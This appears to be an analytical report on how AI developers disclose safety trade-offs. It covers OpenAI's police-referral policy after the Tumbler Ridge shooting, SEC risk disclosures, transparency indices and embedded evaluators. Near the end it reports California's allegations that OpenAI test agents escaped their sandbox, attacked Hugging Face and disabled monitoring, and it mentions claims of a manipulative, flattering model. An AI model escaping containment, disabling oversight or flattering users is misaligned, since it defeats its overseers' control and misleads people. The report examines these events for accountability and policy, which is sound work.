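- TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the chats described gun violence and that staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police.
- The Peak's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* goes further, reporting that several worried employees urged senior leaders to alert the police.
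- British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that the review team recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leadership refused.

If British Columbia is right, OpenAI's safeguard worked until managers overruled it, and a better classifier would have made no difference. But if staff only disagreed about an ambiguous case, the problem was the standard they had to apply.

The ban protected nobody outside ChatGPT. It also didn't keep the shooter off the service, because she used a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the attack. OpenAI gave the police information about both accounts only after the killings.

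### The change from planning to risk

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible and would refer the same account if the company discovered it now. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, gives the new wording.

| | In June 2025 | In April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What justifies a referral | "Credible and imminent planning" | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
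| A user who doesn't mention a target, a weapon or a time | Probably no referral | Possible referral |
| Help with difficult cases | Not described | Mental health and behavioural experts |
| Result for the shooter's account | A ban | A ban and a referral, according to OpenAI |

The change from "planning" to "risk" matters because people can be dangerous without typing out a plan. But the new wording still requires the risk to be imminent, and the attack came eight months after the ban. Readers therefore can't tell from the published rule why the account would now qualify. OpenAI may read "imminent" loosely, or the conversations may have been more alarming than its public statements suggest. OpenAI may also judge the account differently now that it knows the owner killed eight people.

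O'Leary wrote that the work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", so at least some of it predated the attack. If OpenAI had rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old criteria, it might have found this one in time. O'Leary doesn't mention a recheck or promise one. Rechecking would reduce privacy because it means reading people's old conversations again, but it would affect only users whom OpenAI had already banned over violence.

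The April post also describes the steps before a referral. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Only a small share of cases reach that stage, and OpenAI contacts the police only if it finds an imminent and credible risk. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an older description of the reviewers as "a small team trained on our usage policies".

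The police can also ask OpenAI for information. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) hands over a user's data only in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant, or when it sincerely believes that somebody could die or be badly hurt in an emergency. But police who don't know a user is dangerous have no reason to ask, so if a threat appears only in a chat, they will learn of it only if OpenAI refers it to them.

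O'Leary made four other commitments: direct contacts with the Canadian police, referrals to local support services for users in distress, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. The reviews could affect privacy the most, because a lower threshold means staff read more conversations, even if the police never hear about them.

On 30 October OpenAI announced further limits on what ChatGPT tells people about violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) explains that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. When a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that could be misused. OpenAI is working on applying these stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without warning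 signs. Adults misclassified as minors will then also lose practical information about weapons, and a historian of mass shootings will lose detail even after proving her age.

### How many innocent people a looser standard would expose

OpenAI also said in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so readers can't tell how much the number has changed. They also can't tell how many of the referrals concerned people who were really dangerous.

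To see why the second question matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's staff review 100,000 accounts a year for signs of violence, and 20 of those accounts belong to people who will attack somebody.

| | Strict: a specific plan | Flexible: serious warning signs | Broad: any worrying talk of violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future attackers reported | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
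| Share of other users reported | 0.1% | 0.8% | 10% |
| Other users reported | 100 | 800 | 9,998 |
| Other users reported for each attacker | 25 | 80 | 625 |

The flexible standard produces 810 reports a year, which is close to OpenAI's recent rate if all of OpenAI's referrals were about violence. Nearly 99% of those reports are about people who would not have attacked anyone, even though the reviewers clear more than 99% of such people.

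The flexible standard identifies six more attackers than the strict one and exposes 700 more innocent people, or about 117 for each additional attacker. The broad standard identifies six more attackers than the flexible one but exposes about 9,200 more innocent people, or about 1,530 for each additional attacker.

A report doesn't always prevent an attack. If the police can stop one in four of the attackers they hear about, the flexible standard prevents 1.5 more attacks a year than the strict one. Each additional attack prevented comes with about 470 extra reports on innocent people. Under the broad standard, the figure is about 6,100.

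Most people would probably accept 470 unnecessary police visits to prevent another Tumbler Ridge. But few of the 20 attackers would kill eight people, and some would only injure someone in a fight. The broad standard is much harder to defend, particularly because officers handling thousands of extra reports would have less time for the 16 that matter.

In all three columns, OpenAI staff read the conversations of 100,000 people. A strict referral standard means that fewer of those people are reported to the police, but it doesn't reduce the number whose conversations staff read.

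The example also counts a report as only harmful to anyone who isn't a future attacker. Some of these people would be in a crisis, and a visit from a trained officer or a mental health worker might help them. Others might be frightened, lose a job or come to harm during the visit. The number of referrals alone isn't enough to estimate the balance of benefit and harm. OpenAI would have to publish how many accounts its staff reviewed, how many they would have referred under the old criteria, and how many referrals the police considered worth pursuing. It plans to begin publishing a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), and that would be an obvious place for those figures.

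### The families, British Columbia and the case for reporting

*Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI* (Sagan, 2026) reports that the families of seven victims, including a girl who survived, sued OpenAI for negligence in a California federal court in April 2026. In an earlier lawsuit, the family of a critically injured girl had claimed that OpenAI knew of the shooter's plans and chose not to alert the police. They also accused the company of rushing a model to market without enough safety testing.

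Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province had announced plans to sue in July, and on 21 September it said it had filed its case in California. It argues that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the killings, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe while its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". No court had tested any of the allegations against OpenAI when the province sued.

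The case for reporting is strong even without the disputed claims. OpenAI's staff had already read the shooter's conversations and considered them serious enough to ban her, so she no longer had privacy from the company. Her remaining privacy interest was in keeping the information from the police, who were much better placed to find out whether she had access to guns. OpenAI has also said that it would now refer the account to the police, which concedes that its old standard was too strict for this case.

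It is less clear that a call would have prevented the attack. TechCrunch reports that local police already knew about the shooter from a visit to her home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also posted about guns on Reddit and apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting. A report from OpenAI might have led officers to connect these signs, or they might have visited eight months before the attack, found no crime and left. The province wrote that a call "could have" prevented the killings, which is easier to defend than saying it "would have".

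OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. Many of the witnesses and much of the evidence about the causes of the shooting are there, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The company points to the roles of the police, mental health services, gun regulation and schools. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, answers that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the shooter.

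OpenAI's argument is partly about where to hold the trial, but it also previews a defence on causation. Tesla similarly told a Florida jury that the driver was to blame, and the jury divided responsibility between the two. A court could also divide responsibility between OpenAI and the institutions that knew about the shooter.

### The case for restraint

People talk to chatbots about violence for many reasons, and few are planning any. OpenAI's April post mentions users who ask about the news, express fear or anger, or discuss violence in fiction, history and politics. A crime novelist might ask ChatGPT how a character would feel before a shooting, and an abused wife might write that she wants her husband dead. A reviewer who has only the text may not be able to tell that one is writing a novel or that the other is being abused, and a police visit could put the wife in greater danger.

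Altman's comparison with doctors and lawyers supports some restraint but not silence, since he accepts that confidentiality has exceptions in those professions. A doctor who breaks a confidence has usually met the patient and can ask another question first, whereas OpenAI's reviewers judge strangers, often in other countries, whose jokes and slang they may not understand. OpenAI therefore has good reason to consult experts, as it now does, and to know something about local police before contacting them.

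Vaishnavi J worries that age prediction comes close to surveillance, because it relies on watching how people behave. The same objection applies to monitoring for violence, which examines what users write. People may accept this for threats to life but reasonably fear that the list of reportable subjects will grow. A government that wanted to find protesters or women seeking illegal abortions could press a company to use the same process of flagging, review and referral. OpenAI's promise to follow international human rights norms when governments request data is some protection, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

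Fear of the police could also stop people from seeking help. Vaishnavi J warns that a lonely teenager who gets a flat refusal from a chatbot may feel dismissed and look for comfort in riskier places. Her warning is about refusals, but the prospect of a police visit would probably discourage people more. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might then tell nobody, so ChatGPT could not direct him to a crisis service.

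This could make a broad standard partly self-defeating. If dangerous users learn to avoid ChatGPT or move to an open-weight model on their own computers, the share of attackers that OpenAI identifies will fall while reports on innocent people continue. The size of this effect is unknown because OpenAI hasn't published any evidence on whether people changed what they confide after learning about police referrals.

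These objections are strong against the broad standard but fairly weak against the flexible one. A novelist is unlikely to be reported under a rule that requires serious warning signs and an expert's opinion. The flexible standard would still expose hundreds of innocent people a year in the example, so OpenAI should tell them afterwards when it is safe to do so. The April post says that users can appeal against enforcement decisions such as bans, but it doesn't describe a way to contest a police referral.

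### The fight over the chat records

OpenAI and the authorities have also disputed who may see the shooter's conversations. British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner asked for them in February 2026, along with the company's policies and practices. OpenAI didn't comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to hand over the information, according to CityNews Toronto's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

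OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The commissioner's office announced the challenge in its *Newsroom* on 27 October. Holliday (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner’s Tumbler Ridge investigation* that the company aims to end the investigation itself, which would go further than withholding particular documents.

The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether that was appropriate, including "the potential for responses to influence behaviour". Whether OpenAI should have called the police is not its main focus. A privacy regulator is therefore examining whether the chatbot's replies could have affected the shooter, a question largely missing from the debate about police referrals. If ChatGPT encouraged her, better replies might have done more good than a call to the police.

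OpenAI could argue that handing over a user's conversations would weaken the privacy Altman promised. That argument has some merit as a general rule, but it is weaker here because the user is dead, OpenAI has already given the police information about her accounts, and the body asking is a privacy regulator. OpenAI also has an interest in keeping damaging records from people who are suing it. Scassa observes in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that large American technology companies often dispute the power of Canada's privacy commissioners to investigate them, so OpenAI's challenge may have little to do with this user.

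In early December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations in the lawsuits there, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep them confidential and removed most of the redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

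Outsiders should be able to judge from the conversations whether the June 2025 account contained credible and imminent planning. To find out whether managers overruled the review team, the families would also need OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 and any written reasons for its decision not to call the police.

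## What the cases share and what public records leave out

Outsiders can learn much more about the developer's choices for some of the six products than for others. The Tumbler Ridge families needed a court order to see the shooter's conversations, and they may never learn why OpenAI decided not to call the police.

| Product | Misuse | Who foresaw it | What the developer traded | Measurements it published | When it wrote down its reasons | Who outside could check |
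| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Autopilot | Drivers stop watching the road | Tesla and the NTSB | Convenience against oversight | Crash rates that mix different kinds of road | After fatal crashes, and only for the recall remedy | NHTSA and the courts |
| Grok's image editor | Sexual images of real people | Consumer groups and a rival developer | Ease of use against other people's privacy | Apparently none | After the images spread, in short announcements | Anyone with an account, and regulators |
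| Biology filters | Help with biological weapons | Anthropic and OpenAI | Usefulness to biologists and speed of release against safety | Error rates, and tests of how much the models help | Before any known attack | Outside testers, in part |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | Anthropic | Wide access against time to fix flaws | Tests of hacking ability | At the restricted release, in a few sentences | The AI Security Institute and selected partners |
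| Claude Code's auto mode | Programmers approve dangerous actions without reading them | Anthropic | Speed against oversight | Miss rates and wrong blocks | After incidents among its own staff, but before launch | Anyone with an account, and Apollo Research |
| ChatGPT | Users plan violence | OpenAI | Privacy against public safety | The number of police referrals | General priorities before the shooting, the standard for calling the police after it | Courts and a privacy commissioner |

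Someone foresaw the misuse in every case, but they couldn't always change the product. The NTSB could only recommend limits on Autopilot, and the groups that complained about Grok Imagine could only write to regulators. Companies that foresaw misuse themselves didn't always build good safeguards either. Tesla had tested the ways drivers might misuse Autopilot and still sold it with a weak attention check.

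When developers explained a decision before any harm occurred, the safeguard was usually part of the launch. A company that explains why its model needs special protection looks responsible and technically advanced. Tesla would not have gained a similar benefit by explaining why it chose a steering-wheel sensor over a camera. An early explanation is therefore weak evidence that the decision was good.

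The developers published far more about how their systems perform than about the people their choices affect. Anthropic reports the share of all traffic that its biology filter refuses, but not the share of biologists' questions it refuses. OpenAI reports how many people it referred to the police without reporting how many of them were harmless.

Outsiders could test some of these choices by using the product. Reuters reporters needed fewer than 100 requests to show that Grok's new limits didn't work. Nobody can test OpenAI's standard for calling the police that way, so a written explanation matters more there, but OpenAI published it only after people had died.

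All six products attracted enough attention to leave a substantial public record, so these cases probably make developers look more open than they usually are. Studies of larger samples support this.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities. Companies can face legal liability for misleading statements, so these filings should be more reliable than a blog post.

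Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI went on to cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. They matched the two in three steps:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the company that provided or used the AI system in each incident. It also gave the incident one of 24 risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities.
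2. The model gave the same risk types to passages about AI in the companies' filings.
3. The researchers checked whether the incident's risk type was in the company's filings when the incident began, and whether it was in the next regular filing. (A separate report of the incident itself also counted as later disclosure.)

A human coder labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages and agreed closely with the model.

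Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the method works. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful content from its AI, so the researchers counted the risk type as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings didn't mention that type of harm before or after, so the researchers counted the incident as missed.

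For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after.

| | Risk type disclosed before | Not disclosed before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents (950) therefore belonged to a risk type that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes, wrong answers and security breaches, but for only 2% (about 4 of 169) of harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance and damage to the news media.

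Investors' interests are the most likely explanation. A crash can lead to a recall, a lawsuit and lost sales, so a carmaker's shareholders want to know about the risk. Disinformation harms the public at large, and few individuals can sue over it, so it may never cost the company anything. Even when companies did disclose safety failures, the relevant passages usually named only the company as a victim (245 of 383 incidents).

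The gap is just as wide within single companies, so differences in the harms that companies cause don't seem to explain it. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and Microsoft for 60%, but neither had done so for any of its harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues couldn't observe what each incident cost, so they can't rule out that the companies kept quiet about some expensive harms to society.

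Fraud fits the theory less well. 42% of fraud incidents were of a type the company had not disclosed, even though scams that use its AI might seem to threaten its business. In most of them, a user or outsider misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims lost the money, and US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

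### How generous the match is

The finding that half of the risk types were disclosed overstates how well the companies disclosed risks, because matching by risk type gives full credit for very general warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up during long conversations, and the researchers counted this risk as disclosed because Microsoft had told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed". In a check of 94 matches, the model classified 43 as relying on warnings this general.

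The result also depends on the number of categories. With 7 broad categories instead of 24, the share of missed incidents would have fallen from 50% to 42%, and the share of missed harms to society from 98% to 58%. The 2% figure therefore depends on using the narrower categories, which seem fairer because the broad ones would treat a warning about wrong chatbot answers as a warning about damage to public information.

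The 50% is also an average over a decade in which disclosure improved. Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first six months of 2026. Harms to society were the exception, with 96% still missed since the start of 2024. Companies don't seem to have improved because of their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new risk type, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the company. Most companies added the warnings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT.

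The study covers malicious use less well than failures. Malicious use made up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because the reports often name no company. Rao and colleagues found a similar gap in model cards, where developers rarely mentioned malicious use. The sample also leaves out companies that weren't registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, Anthropic and X. Tesla is the only developer from the six cases that it includes.

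A company can score well on this measure of disclosure without documenting any trade-offs. Tesla had disclosed the risk type in advance for 93% of its incidents. It foresaw over-reliance on driver assistance and began warning investors about it in February 2016, more than three years before the Key Largo crash. But those warnings don't explain why Tesla chose a weak attention check or what a better one would have cost.

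Companies also rarely update their warnings with what they have learned. They reported the incident themselves in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. In another 23, they rewrote a warning to mention the specific technology, product or harm.

### What developers publish about agents and models

Agents that act on their own need clearer safety records than chatbots do, because their output may take effect before anyone reads it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety.

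The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%, compared with 17% of all fields, including price and technical features. Developers of 25 agents published no internal safety results, and for 23 agents the researchers found no information about outside testing. Only four agents had their own system card. Developers of the others often relied on a report about the underlying model, which can't show what happens once that model is connected to a browser or a company's files.

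Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and an agent from Moonshot AI had it in one. The researchers didn't test the agents, so the index shows that Anthropic published something on each subject but not whether its safeguards worked. The index also predates auto mode. An empty field may mean that the developer tested the agent but kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments.

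*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers of large general-purpose models scores out of 100 for openness about training data, computing power, risks and use. It appears to be the latest edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. xAI, which makes Grok, tied for last place with 14.

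The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this exaggerates how much openness declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions and set a higher bar for several of them. They also added companies that scored badly, such as xAI and Midjourney. Still, part of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not for 2025.

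The scores also partly reflect how much each company cooperated. Companies that prepared their own report for the index scored considerably higher than those, including xAI and Anthropic, that left the researchers to search for the information.

Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release, including how people use the models and what effects that use has. Without data on use, outsiders can't estimate the base rate of misuse, which they need to judge whether a filter's threshold is reasonable. Developers were more open about tests, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them.

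### What an evaluator found in the private version

An outsider who reads only public documents can't tell what a company removed from them. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report because it read both. The report covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

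Anthropic's public wording removed the uncertainty where it mattered most, though the wording wasn't false and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which a reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

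### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR could make this comparison because Anthropic gave it unusual access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and took no payment. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks.

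OpenAI followed in November, announcing four outside evaluators for its systems on the day California sued it (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) names the evaluators as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Each arrangement gives the company some control over what the evaluators publish.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do |
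| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, on older terms | The internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive private data, and interviews with staff | Redact private information, though METR may disclose that it did |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

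Anthropic had more power over the earlier review than over the later assessment, but used it less. The older terms allowed it to block the review, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the later assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic probably redacted more the second time because METR had seen far more that was worth hiding.

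The public got METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but not most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly makes up for this with a table of the important evidence that the evaluators could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see what is missing, which they can't do with an ordinary system card.

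Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on the companies' permission to keep doing this work. Its two reviews covered the pace of research and the models' behaviour. Neither addressed a trade-off like Fable 5's biology filter, where an evaluator could ask how many dangerous requests the old and new versions missed.

### Judging foreseeability after the Hugging Face break-in

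Courts and regulators usually ask whether harm was foreseeable only after it has happened. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will be an important test, although the harm didn't come from a customer's misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when hundreds of its agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

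The state sued on 16 November for unfair business practices and public nuisance. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and gives several reasons:

- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- It knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively, but deliberately tested them without the safeguards it puts on public versions.
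- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

The decade of warnings is the weakest of these. Almost anyone in the field could have predicted that somebody would eventually use AI to attack computers, and an engineer can't use a prediction that broad to decide which test to stop. The alleged signs in the preceding weeks are much stronger evidence, because agents that have escaped once can do so again.

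Hindsight can still make such signs look clearer than they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's monitors raised 2,000 alerts in those weeks and 10 of them came from escaped agents. A lawyer who knows about the attack can pick out those 10, but an engineer at the time would have had to find them among 1,990 others. A court would need to see all 2,000 alerts and how staff handled them to judge the engineer fairly.

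Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. These counts don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. The state also complains that it can't get complete information, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

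OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the Attorney General.

The first part of this reply may help OpenAI show that it was no worse than its competitors. But it is a poor answer on foreseeability, since OpenAI could foresee a problem that every lab has identified. The better defence would be that its precautions were reasonable given what it knew in July, and OpenAI would need detailed records from before the attack to prove this. No court appears to have ruled on any of this yet.

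### Do candid records invite lawsuits?

A developer's lawyer might read California's complaint and advise the company to publish less. The state cites OpenAI's warnings as evidence that the company knew the danger. Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's recent disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both after the attack, when it was trying to be more open.

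Other plaintiffs have used internal warnings in the same way. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes claims that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously flattering to users. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general accused the company in June 2026 of ignoring and suppressing such warnings. Employees who read about these cases may well decide to raise concerns by phone rather than in writing.

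US securities law also gives companies a reason to stay quiet, because saying nothing about a risk can be safer than disclosing only part of what they know. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened may be misleading investors. Facebook paid $100 million to settle such a case over the misuse of its users' data.

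Silence can also get companies sued. California objects to the incidents OpenAI didn't disclose as much as to those it did, and British Columbia is suing over a warning that OpenAI never passed on. Tesla never gave a public reason for its original attention check, and a jury still awarded $243 million against it. But these cases include only companies whose silence became public, and nobody can count the ones that kept quiet without consequences.

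Outsiders could also examine a system while there is still time to fix it. Kim and colleagues distinguish this kind of assurance, which is meant to improve a system throughout its development, from audits, which usually come after release and look for violations. A team will probably speak more freely to someone who is helping it. But nothing in the method prevents the report from being used in court, so a company worried about lawsuits might still ask for a vague one.

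Legislators could also make disclosure compulsory, so that candid companies are at less of a disadvantage. The effect would depend on what companies had to disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' warnings about cybersecurity used to be associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure. By contrast, injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. One reason may be that accident records are specific to each company, so they can't be copied from a competitor as warnings can.

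The objection is therefore stronger for explanations than for measurements. A company has good legal reasons to be vague about why it rejected a safer design, but it has less room to be vague if the law requires it to disclose how many times it lost control of an agent or how many people it reported to the police. Numbers alone would still leave out the rejected options, which are often what readers most need to judge a trade-off.

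Legislators could encourage companies to record those options by barring plaintiffs from using the records in court. Engineers might then write more honestly. But people like the family of Naibel Benavides Leon would lose some of the best evidence of what a company knew, and companies would face less legal risk for ignoring dangers they knew about.
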